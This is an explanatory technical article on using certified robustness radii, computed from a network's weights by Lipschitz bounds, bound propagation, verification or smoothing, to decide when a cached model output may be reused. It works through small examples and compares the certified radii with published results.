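# Can certificates computed from a network's weights guarantee when a cached output may be reused?

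## What must be proved before a cached output can replace a forward pass?

A neural network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, its weights, built in. It turns one list of numbers (pixel values, sensor readings, codes for pieces of text) into another, such as scores for the possible labels of a photograph or the possible next words of a sentence. One full run of the calculation is called a forward pass, and it takes far longer than looking up a stored result. For network-traffic classifiers, Finamore, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Deep Learning Classification with Error-controlled Approximate-key Caching*, put a forward pass at hundreds of milliseconds and reading a stored result from memory at less than a microsecond.

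A cache stores outputs along with the inputs that produced them. When a new query is similar enough to a stored input, the cache returns the stored output and skips the forward pass. This is called a cache hit, and the hit rate is the share of queries that result in one. Caches differ in what counts as "similar enough", and that criterion determines whether reusing an output requires a proof.

### Exact and approximate reuse

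The simplest cache reuses an output only when the new query is identical to the old one. The internet company Cloudflare runs a gateway between applications and AI providers. Cloudflare's *Caching* describes how the gateway recognises a repeated request by hashing the provider, the model, the credentials and the full text of the request into one key, so any change to the request body changes the key. Exact-match caching needs no theory, because a deterministic network gives the same output for the same input. If a language model picks its words partly at random, the stored answer is still one the model gave to exactly that prompt.

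Language models also allow exact reuse of part of a computation. A transformer, the architecture behind most of them, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes intermediate vectors for each token, called keys and values, which other tokens use. Under causal attention, the usual arrangement, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that open with the same thousand tokens therefore share the keys and values of those tokens, and a server can store them for reuse. This is called prefix caching, or KV caching, and it shortens a forward pass but does not replace it. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the design page of a widely used open-source server, describes a method that cuts the prompt into blocks and hashes each block together with everything before it. With blocks of four tokens, a request that shares its first ten tokens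 with an earlier one reuses eight. According to the page, this does not change the model's outputs. OpenAI likewise requires the entire prefix to match, and its documentation adds that the model still generates a new response each time, so two identical requests may get different answers.

Even this exactness depends on causal attention. *Archer* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which revise a whole draft repeatedly and let every token draw on every other. In these models, changing one word in the response also changes the keys and values of the prompt, so reusing the old ones is an approximation. *Physical AI* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models for robots and other machines, similarly finds that reuse can be exact for a fixed prefix but is generally approximate from one camera observation to the next.

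Approximate matching is useful because exact repeats can be very rare. *Similarity Caching* (Neglia, Garetto and Leonardi, 2019) points out that an exact-match cache has a hit rate of zero when queries are drawn from a continuous distribution. Text is not continuous, but people seldom phrase a question the same way twice. *SemanticALLI* (2026) tested a cache of full outputs on 500 prompts and recorded no exact hits but 194 hits on similar prompts. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) cites studies in which about a third of web searches and chatbot queries repeat or closely resemble earlier ones.

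Similarity caching targets those near-repeats. As Finamore and colleagues define it, the cache returns the stored output for input x when the distance between x and the new query falls below a threshold. A semantic cache applies this to language models. It turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place texts of similar meaning close together, and compares embeddings. In an example from *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a cache that has answered "Which city is Canada's capital?" can reuse that answer for "What is the capital of Canada?"

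Similarity caching assumes that close inputs have close outputs, but an ordinary similarity cache never checks this. Finamore and colleagues make this criticism about classifiers, where two neighbouring inputs can belong to different classes. Commercial products let the customer decide how similar two inputs must be. Cloudflare's *Similarity cache*, which compares prompts by their overlapping runs of words, offers four thresholds, from "super_strict_match" to "anything_goes". At the loosest, a question about today's weather can return the stored answer to "Give me the forecast". That is probably harmless, but the threshold reflects only how much risk the customer accepts and gives no information about the model.

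A cache's validity region is the set of queries for which it accepts a cached output in place of a forward pass. In exact-match caching, this region is a single point, so *LAWS* (Magarshak, 2026) treats KV caching as the limiting case of a cache with a validity radius of zero. A similarity cache's region extends beyond a single point and includes inputs on which nobody has run the network, so the region's boundary needs justification only in a similarity cache. Magarshak proposes computing that boundary from the network's weights, without test queries.

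### Distance, margin and certificate

Any such argument starts with a measure of distance between inputs, and two are standard. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single number. The two can differ greatly. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and changing every one by 0.01 moves the photograph 0.01 in L-infinity but about 0.55 in L2, while changing only one number by 0.55 moves it 0.55 in both.

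A certificate is a proof that a network's output stays the same, or within a stated tolerance, for every input in a stated region. The region is usually a ball around one input x, and its radius is called the certified radius. The largest possible radius is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network labels differently. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) calls this the robust radius and notes that computing it is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which are very common. Computing it exactly is therefore impractical for large networks. The certified radius is a lower bound on the robust radius, so a cache that reuses labels only within the certified radius may miss some valid reuses, but it will never return a label different from the one the network would give.

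The certificates that matter most here combine a classifier's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest scores, with its Lipschitz constant. This constant is the smallest number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. Because L limits how fast the scores can change, a larger margin means the input must move farther before the label can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the subject, shows that in L2 distance the label cannot change within a radius of the margin divided by L√2. The true L is rarely available, so in practice certificates use a Lipschitz bound, a proven upper limit on L, which gives a smaller radius.

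Neither the margin nor the Lipschitz constant is much use alone. A confident score, by itself, is no evidence that a neighbouring query would get the same label. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one small photograph for an ordinary 56-layer classifier. It starts at 10.2 and falls to zero about 0.07 away in L2 distance. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph.

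### The reuse rule

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) states what it takes for a certified radius R at input x to be sound. Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to x. Then

for every input x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R, then f(x′) = f(x),

where the double bars stand for the chosen distance. Now let x be an input stored in a cache, with label f(x), and let q be a new query with ‖q − x‖ ≤ R. The definition holds for every x′ in the ball, so it holds for q, and f(q) = f(x). The stored label is the label that a forward pass on q would have produced. That is the whole proof. Researchers developed these certificates to rule out adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to flip the label, but the statement has no attacker in it. It covers every input in the ball, however the input came about.

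A linear classifier illustrates the rule because its certified radius has an exact formula, the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. In this example, the classifier has two inputs, weights (3, 4) and an offset of −5, and its label is the sign of the score. The stored input (3, 4) scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The weight vector has length 5, which is also the Lipschitz constant in L2, so the certified radius is 20/5 = 4. The query (1, 2) is 2.8 away, so it may reuse the stored label, and its score of 6 is also positive. The query (6, 8) is 5 away, so it has to go through the network, although its label turns out to be the same. The point (−1, 0) differs from the stored input by 4 in each coordinate, so its L-infinity distance is 4. A cache that compared that distance with the L2 radius would count a hit and return the wrong label, because the point's score is −8.

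The radius depends on the stored input, so the cache needs to compute it only once per entry. With a known Lipschitz bound, the cache can compute the radius from the margin, which the forward pass that filled the entry already produced. Other methods, such as formal verification, take more computation. For each later query, the cache only has to measure the distance to the stored input and compare it with the radius.

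A hit at q does not create a new entry with its own radius, because no forward pass took place there. The query inherits only a radius of R − ‖q − x‖, which keeps it inside the old ball, so repeated hits cannot extend the region the cache covers. The nearest stored input is not always the right one to check, since it may have a tiny radius while a more distant entry has one large enough to cover the query. Finding a suitable entry therefore requires a search, which adds overhead, as Finamore and colleagues warn for similarity caches in general. Deciding what to store can also be hard. Neglia and colleagues consider a cache in which every entry covers all queries within distance 1, as certificates of equal radius would provide, and prove that choosing the best fixed set of entries is NP-hard even in two dimensions.

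### Same label, close output, correct answer

So far the target has been the label that the model would have given, which suits a classifier but not a robot controller that outputs joint speeds. For the controller, the natural target is an output within some tolerance δ of the model's own. A Lipschitz constant L guarantees this when ‖q − x‖ ≤ δ/L, because the output then changes by at most L · δ/L = δ. This radius doesn't depend on the margin, and with a single L for the whole network it is the same for every cache entry.

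These two targets can give very different regions. In the linear example, holding the score to within 1 of its stored value allows a distance of only 0.2, while the label is safe out to 4. Near the boundary between two labels, keeping the label can be the stricter target, because a tiny change in the scores is enough to flip it. He and colleagues treat the two targets separately in their analysis of diffusion language models. They first bound the error in the model's scores by a constant times the square root of the number of response tokens that have changed since the last refresh. If that bound is smaller than the change in scores needed to alter the next decoding step, the step comes out as it would have without the cache. To guarantee that the whole generated text is the same, this condition has to hold at every step that reuses cached values. The refresh distance in their running system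 is a setting that trades speed against quality, so the theorem explains the design but doesn't guarantee that any given reuse leaves the output unchanged.

A certificate of this kind establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues state plainly. If the model is confidently wrong at x, it stays confidently wrong throughout the certified ball around x. Even with perfect certificates, a cache would therefore repeat the model's mistake at x for every query in that ball.

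The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse fidelity, which means matching the model's own output, with correctness. Schroeder and colleagues promise a user-chosen limit on their cache's error rate, but they count a response as correct if it matches what the language model itself would have answered. They compare short answers as strings and ask a language model to judge long ones. Certified robust accuracy, the usual score for certified classifiers, mixes fidelity and correctness in another way, since it counts only test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least a given size. A cache that aims only at fidelity could also reuse outputs that are stable but wrong, so the score somewhat understates how many entries would have a usable region.

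### Four conditions

The reuse rule is not in dispute. Whether it is any use depends on four things that the definition takes for granted.

1. Is the region large enough to catch queries? A certified radius of 0.24 around a photograph is a theorem, but it produces a hit only if some later photograph falls inside it.
2. Does the cache measure distance in the space that the certificate covers? A certificate over pixels licenses a check on pixels. A semantic cache compares embeddings, often from a separate model, and a proof about the language model's own input carries over only if somebody also proves how the two spaces relate.
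3. Is the certified function the one that is running? *Getting a-Round Guarantees* distinguishes the ideal radius, which belongs to a function on real numbers, from the radius that a program actually computes, and the computed one need not be sound.
4. Is fidelity to the model what the user needs? Zhou and colleagues warn that motion, new instructions or a change of task can invalidate cached information while the pixels stay much the same. If a fresh forward pass would also have missed the change, the certificate still holds and the answer is still wrong.

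## How is a validity region computed from a network's weights?

Methods for computing a certificate differ mainly in how closely they follow the network's calculation. The method that needs the least computation multiplies together one number per layer, while the most exact checks every possible combination of on and off units. These methods are most fully developed for ReLU networks, where each hidden unit, or neuron, forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the function ReLU(y) = max(y, 0). A neuron is on when the value going into this function is positive, and off otherwise.

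A network small enough to check by hand can serve as an example. It has two inputs, two neurons and one score,

s(x) = 3 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(3x₂) − 3,

and its label is the sign of the score. The cache holds the input (1, 1), which scores 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. A query then arrives at (0.7, 1.2), an L2 distance of 0.36 away. A forward pass would give it a score of 2.1 + 3.6 − 3 = 2.7, so the stored label is right. The cache may return that label only if it can prove this without the forward pass.

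### The Lipschitz-margin certificate

The L2 radius of margin/(L√2) follows from a limit on how far the scores can move. If the input moves by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most Lr. If the winning score falls by a and a rival rises by b, then a² + b² is at most (Lr)², so a + b is at most √2 · Lr, which it reaches when a and b are equal. The label cannot change as long as √2 · Lr is less than the margin. Brau and colleagues give the general form, in which the factor √2 depends on the measure of distance and becomes 2 for L-infinity. A network with a single score, like the one in the example, doesn't need this factor, so its radius is |s|/L.

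The simplest way to bound L, the remaining quantity, is one layer at a time. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a layer's weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector, so the layer can lengthen the difference between two inputs by at most that factor. The bias has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, and ReLU never increases a difference. L is therefore at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

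In the example, the first layer multiplies x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 3, so its norm is 3. The second layer has weights (3, 1), so its norm is √10, or 3.16. The product of the norms is 9.49, and the certified radius is 3/9.49 = 0.316. The query is 0.36 away from the cached input, so the cache has to run the network even though the stored label is correct for it.

The true Lipschitz constant is much smaller. Where both neurons are on, the score is 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3, which changes by at most 3√2 = 4.24 per unit of distance, and it is no steeper anywhere else. That gives a radius of 0.707, exactly the distance from (1, 1) to the nearest point where the label changes, (0.5, 0.5). The product is too high because the first layer stretches x₂ most, while the second gives most weight to the neuron that takes x₁ as input, so no single direction is stretched the most by both layers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity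 in neural networks* (2026) describes a refinement, SeqLip, that accounts for how closely the directions of neighbouring layers align.

Even the exact constant can give too small a radius, because it describes the steepest part of the whole network. The input (−1, 2) also scores 3. Within a distance of 1 from it, the first neuron stays off, so the score changes at a rate of only 3. The label therefore stays the same out to a distance of 1, but the global constant still gives a radius of 0.707. A local Lipschitz bound, which covers only a ball around the stored input, avoids this underestimate, but the cache must compute a new bound for every entry. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, exact local constants are feasible to compute only for small networks.

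### What costlier Lipschitz bounds gain

Another approach bounds all the layers jointly. LipSDP, the best-known method of this type, uses semidefinite programming (SDP), a form of optimisation over matrices, and the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Its reputation comes partly from comparisons with the layer product, which was between a hundred and more than 10²⁰ times higher than LipSDP's bound in some published experiments.

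*Demystifying Lipschitz verification* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap on a three-layer classifier of width 100, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The layer product gave a bound of 26.78, and ECLipsE, a fast SDP method, lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. That reduction would make every certified radius in a cache 50% larger. The bound is computed once per network, so the running time hardly matters at this size.

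More than half of that improvement can be achieved without an SDP. ReLU(cy) equals c · ReLU(y) for any positive c, so dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes the layer product but not the function. Kuang and colleagues searched for the rescaling that makes the product smallest and reached 21.94 in 31 seconds.

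Rescaling can change the certified radius of the example network considerably. ReLU(3x₂) equals 3 ReLU(x₂), so the score can also be written 3 ReLU(x₁) + 3 ReLU(x₂) − 3. The layer norms are then 1 and 4.24, and the simple product gives the full radius of 0.707. If 0.03 ReLU(100x₁) instead replaces the first term of the original score, the function is still the same, but the product rises to about 100 and the radius drops to 0.03. A small certified radius may therefore reflect only how the weights were scaled.

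Kuang and colleagues point out that LipSDP ignores the biases, although the biases determine which neurons can be on together. Their simplest example of a loose layer product is a neuron that computes ReLU(−1000y), where y = ReLU(1000x). Its output is always zero, so the true constant is 0, but the layer product is a million. They also prove that for every ReLU network with more than three hidden layers, there is a slightly wider one that either computes the same function or has an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the network's size can always tell which, so any fast method that never underestimates the constant must greatly overestimate it for some networks.

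### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

A Lipschitz certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports errors in the code of a widely cited certifier by Leino and colleagues. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST classifier and doubled those of the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found label-changing inputs within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

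The power method, the standard way to compute a layer's norm, applies the matrix repeatedly to a starting vector and approaches the norm from below. If it stops early, the norm comes out too small and the certified radius too large, so a cache could reuse an output where it is no longer valid. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, which is never less than the norm. It then repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, computes the same quantity and takes the matching root (the square root after one replacement, the fourth root after two). For the first layer of the example, whose norm is 3, the successive values are 3.16, 3.009 and 3.0001. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, but the certificate remains sound.

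Their certifier works in two stages. The first computes an upper bound on how fast the gap between each pair of scores can change as the input changes. It multiplies together the norms of all layers but the last, then multiplies the result by the length of the difference between the two labels' rows in the last layer. The second stage takes the scores from a forward pass and checks whether each gap is larger than its bound times the requested radius. The researchers proved both stages correct in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, assuming a few standard mathematical facts.

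The first stage took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and 19 hours for a larger network that classifies small colour photographs. The second stage took about 8 milliseconds per output whatever the size of the model, because it uses only the scores and the stored bounds. This suits a cache, which can get a radius for a new entry by dividing each gap by its bound and keeping the smallest result.

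The MNIST result also shows that a layer product isn't always loose. At a radius of 0.3, the certifier verified 95.74% of the test images as robust, and attacks showed that at most about 97.5% could be. That network was trained with Leino's method, which rewards small Lipschitz bounds, so the result doesn't show how tight the product would be for a network trained only for accuracy. The certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes exact real arithmetic, which a running network doesn't use.

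### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes bounds on the values each neuron can take when the input stays within a given region, rather than on how steep the network can be. Interval arithmetic, the simplest version, starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each neuron in turn, until it reaches the scores.

Suppose that both inputs in the example may differ from 1 by up to e, where e is less than 1. Then ReLU(x₁) is at least 1 − e and ReLU(3x₂) is at least 3 − 3e, so the score is at least

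3(1 − e) + (3 − 3e) − 3 = 3 − 6e.

This is positive for every e below 0.5. The certified region is a square (an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5), which contains the L2 ball of the same radius. The cache can now accept the query at 0.36. The same calculation also limits how much the score can change. With e = 0.05, the score stays within 0.3 of its stored value. A controller that needs a close output rather than a stable label could use that bound directly.

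Intervals do not record how neurons vary together. If two neurons always have the same value and a later layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. Interval arithmetic combines the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other and gets a wide range. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation keeps more of this information by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, describe a method of this kind called Fast-Lin. It first finds the lowest value l and the highest value u that can enter each neuron's ReLU. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(y) is just y. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and its output is 0. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u is undecided, and for that one the method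 uses two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

To bound a score from below, the method uses the lower line for neurons that raise the score and the upper line for neurons that reduce it. Repeating this backwards through the layers gives a single linear function of the input that is never above the score. The minimum of this function over a ball is its value at the centre minus the radius times the length of its coefficient vector. A classifier with many labels needs one such calculation for each rival label, applied to the difference between the predicted label's score and the rival's.

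At (1, 1), both neurons stay on throughout any ball of radius less than 1, so the method needs no approximation and gives the true radius of 0.707. It does have to approximate at the stored input (0.2, 1.5), which is closer to a switching point and has a score of 2.1. Within a radius of 0.5, x₁ ranges from −0.3 to 0.7, so the first neuron may be on or off, and its lower line is 0.7x₁. The score is therefore at least 2.1x₁ + 3x₂ − 3. This bound equals 1.92 at the stored input and can fall by at most 0.5 × 3.66 = 1.83 within the ball, so the label cannot change there. The lines depend on the radius being tried, so finding the largest radius that works takes repeated attempts. Here it is about 0.525, slightly below the true value of 0.539.

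On small networks, Weng and colleagues obtained radii within a factor of two or three of the exact ones. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that bound propagation now works on networks with millions of neurons, but that it was designed mainly for L-infinity distance. For L2, SDP methods usually give tighter bounds, but they require so much computation that they only work on much smaller networks. The newest methods, including the one in that paper, build SDP-style bounds into the propagation. This matters for a cache that measures L2 distance, because the corners of a square region, which lie outside the L2 ball, can make a certificate fail.

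### Complete verification

Complete verification removes the approximation by splitting each undecided neuron into two cases, on and off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a solver can check whether any input in the region gets a different label. Any such input is a counterexample. If no case contains one, the label is proved for the whole region. Repeating the check with larger and smaller radii narrows down the exact robust radius.

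For (0.2, 1.5), the score is 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 when x₁ is positive and 3x₂ − 3 when x₁ is negative. In both cases, the nearest point where the score reaches zero is (0, 1), at a distance of 0.539.

With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases. Good solvers discard most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on the hardest instances. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early solver, could take a few hours to check a single input of a network with 300 hidden neurons. They also prove that even approximating the radius is hard. When distance is measured as the sum of the absolute differences, a common choice, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons, unless P = NP.

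The radii for the two stored inputs show that the methods have no fixed ranking:

| Method | Radius at (1, 1) | Radius at (0.2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, layer product as written | 0.316 | 0.221 |
| Lipschitz bound after rescaling | 0.707 | 0.495 |
| Intervals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.707 | 0.525 |
| Complete verification | 0.707 | 0.539 |

Intervals give a smaller radius than the rescaled Lipschitz bound at the first input and a slightly larger one at the second. Every radius in the table is proven, so a cache entry can use the largest one for its input. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to save time. It tries a fast method first and runs a slower one only on inputs that the fast one fails to certify. On one MNIST network, an SDP method alone certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes, and the combination certified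 36% in 72 minutes. Coverage increased partly because the SDP solver often failed to finish on inputs that the fast method could handle.

### Storing the function instead of the output

The cache described so far returns an old output and uses the certificate to justify it. With a ReLU network, the cache can instead compute the exact output for some new queries. The inputs that turn the same neurons on and off as the stored input form its activation region. On that region the network is exactly affine, meaning its output is a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed vector. The cache can store this matrix and vector and apply them to a new query from the region, which gives the same output as a forward pass.

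In the example, both neurons are on at (1, 1), so the region is every point where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, and the stored function is 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3. For the query (0.7, 1.2), this function gives the correct score of 2.7, while the other methods can only return the old score of 3 or its label. The function is also correct at (3, 0.1), which is 2.2 away from (1, 1) and far outside any certified ball. At (0.2, 0.2), it correctly gives −1.8, even though the label there differs from the stored one.

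Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, propose such a cache of functions to speed up predictions. They show how to derive each region's boundaries from the weights, with one inequality per neuron. A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, many of which match no input, and their algorithm finds the regions that exist by searching a tree instead of trying every pattern. A cache that fills up as queries arrive can skip that search, because the forward pass for each new entry already produces its pattern.

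Checking whether a new query belongs to the region can take more computation than the forward pass that the cache was supposed to save. For a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs, a forward pass needs about 59,000 multiplications, while evaluating the stored function needs only 7,840. But the region has 192 inequalities with up to 784 coefficients each, so checking them all takes about 150,000 multiplications. Removing redundant inequalities in advance would reduce this number, though by how much depends on the region.

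A test that takes less computation is to find the largest ball around the stored input that fits inside the region, then check only whether a new input falls within that ball. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives an exact formula for the ball's radius. The formula divides the absolute value of what enters each neuron's ReLU by how fast that value changes with the input. The smallest result across the neurons is the distance to the region's boundary. In the example, the result is 1 for both neurons, so the ball has radius 1 and extends well past the point where the label changes.

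The ball is tiny in trained networks. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance at 10,000 random points for several MNIST networks and found averages between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For 192 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. Points from the training and test images gave similar results. The distance shrinks as networks grow, so the balls are smallest in large networks, where skipping a forward pass would save the most computation. The method also works only on networks made entirely of piecewise linear parts, which rules out standard attention layers.

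### An early attempt to skip computation

Using proven regions to avoid running part of a network predates current work on caching. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues set out to extract rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the label is c". They proved that an input's full on-off pattern defines a convex region on which the network's output is affine, but noted that such regions often have "tiny support". A region may contain only the original input and a few others very close to it.

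Boxes inside such regions are easy to read and quick to check. The researchers computed some for a network from ACAS XU, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that takes readings such as the distance to an intruder and chooses a turning instruction. In one of these boxes, the network outputs "clear of conflict" for distances between 31,900 and 37,976, together with a range of angles and a range of speeds for the drone, but the intruder's heading and speed are each fixed at a single value. Continuous sensor readings would almost never match those two values exactly, so the box would be nearly useless as a cache entry.

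To cover more inputs, Gopinath and colleagues looked for patterns in a single intermediate layer, where inputs that look different can produce similar values. Such a pattern corresponds to a union of many regions in the input space. If a pattern guarantees a label, the program can run the network up to that layer, check whether the neurons match the pattern, and return the label without computing the rest. Gopinath and colleagues point out that this shortcut could not reduce accuracy if the patterns were formally verified.

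The 2019 work built and tested the shortcut with a statistical check in place of a certificate. The test used an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and patterns that held with at least 98% accuracy on 5,000 validation images. Checking these patterns at the first pooling layer cut inference time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. The inferred regions saved computation only in the later layers, because a query still had to pass through the first part of the network before the program could tell whether it could stop.

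Formal proofs were possible on smaller networks. In the ACAS XU network, which has 300 hidden neurons, one pattern covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs. The researchers proved a rule based on it within five minutes, but only after narrowing the pattern twice. Narrowing reduces coverage, so the original count is a poor guide to how many of those inputs the proven rule would cover.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the successor tool, which has the same trade-off. When the solver cannot prove a rule for a whole region, the tool shrinks the region in stages. The last stage is a single input, where the proof always succeeds, but a cache could then reuse the output only for an exact match. One rule for the digit 2 held for all 917 training images that matched it but for only 94.66% of the matching held-out images, which shows why perfect accuracy on a set of data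 cannot replace a proof. The paper's list of uses since 2019 includes repairing networks, measuring test coverage and monitoring networks in operation, but not skipping computation.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also produces a certified radius, but computes it from samples of the network's outputs. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. The function that returns this label is called the smoothed classifier. Nearby inputs have heavily overlapping distributions of noisy copies, so the vote shares cannot change abruptly between them. If the leading label has a share p above one half, the smoothed classifier's label stays the same within an L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input number and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of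 standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

Brau and colleagues note that the method treats the network as a black box. It needs no layer norms or analysis of individual neurons, so it can certify models whose internals the weight-based methods cannot handle. However, its certificate is not computed from the weights, and using it in a cache would change the guarantee in two ways.

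The first change is that the certificate describes the smoothed classifier instead of the original network. Suppose that the original network gives a different label in a thin strip near the stored input. Few noisy copies land in the strip, so it barely affects the vote, and the certified region extends across it. A query inside the strip would then receive the smoothed classifier's label instead of the network's. The guarantee holds only for a system that uses the smoothed classifier for every answer, including the answers it computes afresh. Such a system would save more computation with each cache hit, because each hit replaces many runs of the network instead of one.

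The guarantee also becomes probabilistic. The method can only estimate p from a finite sample, so it uses a lower confidence limit, and a higher confidence level requires more samples or a smaller radius. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a cache with 10,000 entries may contain about ten invalid ones. The errors would be spread unevenly over the queries, since a popular invalid entry could return wrong labels repeatedly.

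## Are certified regions large and cheap enough to produce cache hits?

For photographs, the most useful L2 regions computed from a network's weights come from networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network of this type that beat earlier ones on nearly every measure, so its results are a fair guide to how large such regions can be.

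### The radii that current networks reach

LipNeXt consists of steps that cannot stretch the difference between two inputs. It multiplies by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, shifts some of the image's features by one position to mix information between neighbouring points, and takes absolute values. Most of these steps preserve lengths exactly, so the layer product is 1 and is a much tighter bound than it would be for an ordinary network.

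The table gives results for the largest version tested on each of two standard image collections. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column converts the radius into the largest brightness change that stays within it when applied equally to every pixel. The conversion assumes pixel values between 0 and 1 and, for ImageNet, the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

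| Images and network size | L2 radius | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Brightness change allowed, in grey levels of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 512 million weights | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, same network | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10, same network | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.95 |
| ImageNet, 2 billion weights | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.09 |
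| ImageNet, 2 billion weights, trained separately | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.66 |

The best unconstrained classifiers, which are trained on far more images, exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet. A service that switched to the last network in the table would get 59% of ImageNet queries wrong, and that error rate would apply to all queries, including those that miss the cache.

Certified robust accuracy excludes stable wrong answers, but on CIFAR-10 this makes little difference to a cache. Between 55.8% and 63.1% of test images have a certified radius of at least 108/255, depending on how many of the 7.3% that are misclassified have stable answers. On ImageNet, the share with a certified radius of at least 1 could be anywhere from 22.4% to 81.4%. It is probably near the low end, since wrong answers tend to have small margins, but the published score isn't enough to confirm this.

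Larger networks can help, though slowly. When Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, giving it about sixteen times as many weights, its certified robust accuracy at radius 1 on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, increasing the number of weights from 64 million to 256 million lowered certified robust accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding artificially generated training images raised the larger network's score to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy, so further gains would need much more data than earlier ones.

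### Everyday changes that leave the ball

Raising every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by one grey level moves the image by √3072/255 = 0.217. Nobody would notice the change, but it is larger than the radius of 36/255, or 0.141. It falls within the radius of 72/255, and the radius of 108/255 covers a change of almost two levels.

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change of one grey level is an L2 distance of 1.52, which is outside radius 1. The change exceeds radius 1 in any square colour photograph more than 147 pixels wide. L2 distance adds up small changes across all the pixels, so a fixed radius allows less change per pixel as the image grows.

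A cache is most likely to produce hits when the camera never moves. Suppose the scene doesn't change and sensor noise has a standard deviation of one grey level in each input value. Two frames of 32 by 32 pixels are then about 0.31 apart. An entry with a radius of 108/255, or 0.42, would cover the second frame, but one with a radius of 72/255, or 0.28, would not. At 224 by 224 pixels, the frames are about 2.15 apart, and an entry with a radius of 1 would cover the second frame only if the noise stayed below half a grey level.

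Image services often receive the same picture twice, saved with different compression. Engineers would usually call a compressed copy very good if its signal-to-noise ratio is 40 decibels, which means a typical error of 1% of the pixel range. Such a copy is 0.55 from the original at CIFAR-10 size and 3.9 away at ImageNet size, outside every radius in the table. Unaltered copies don't need a certificate because an exact-match cache would catch them.

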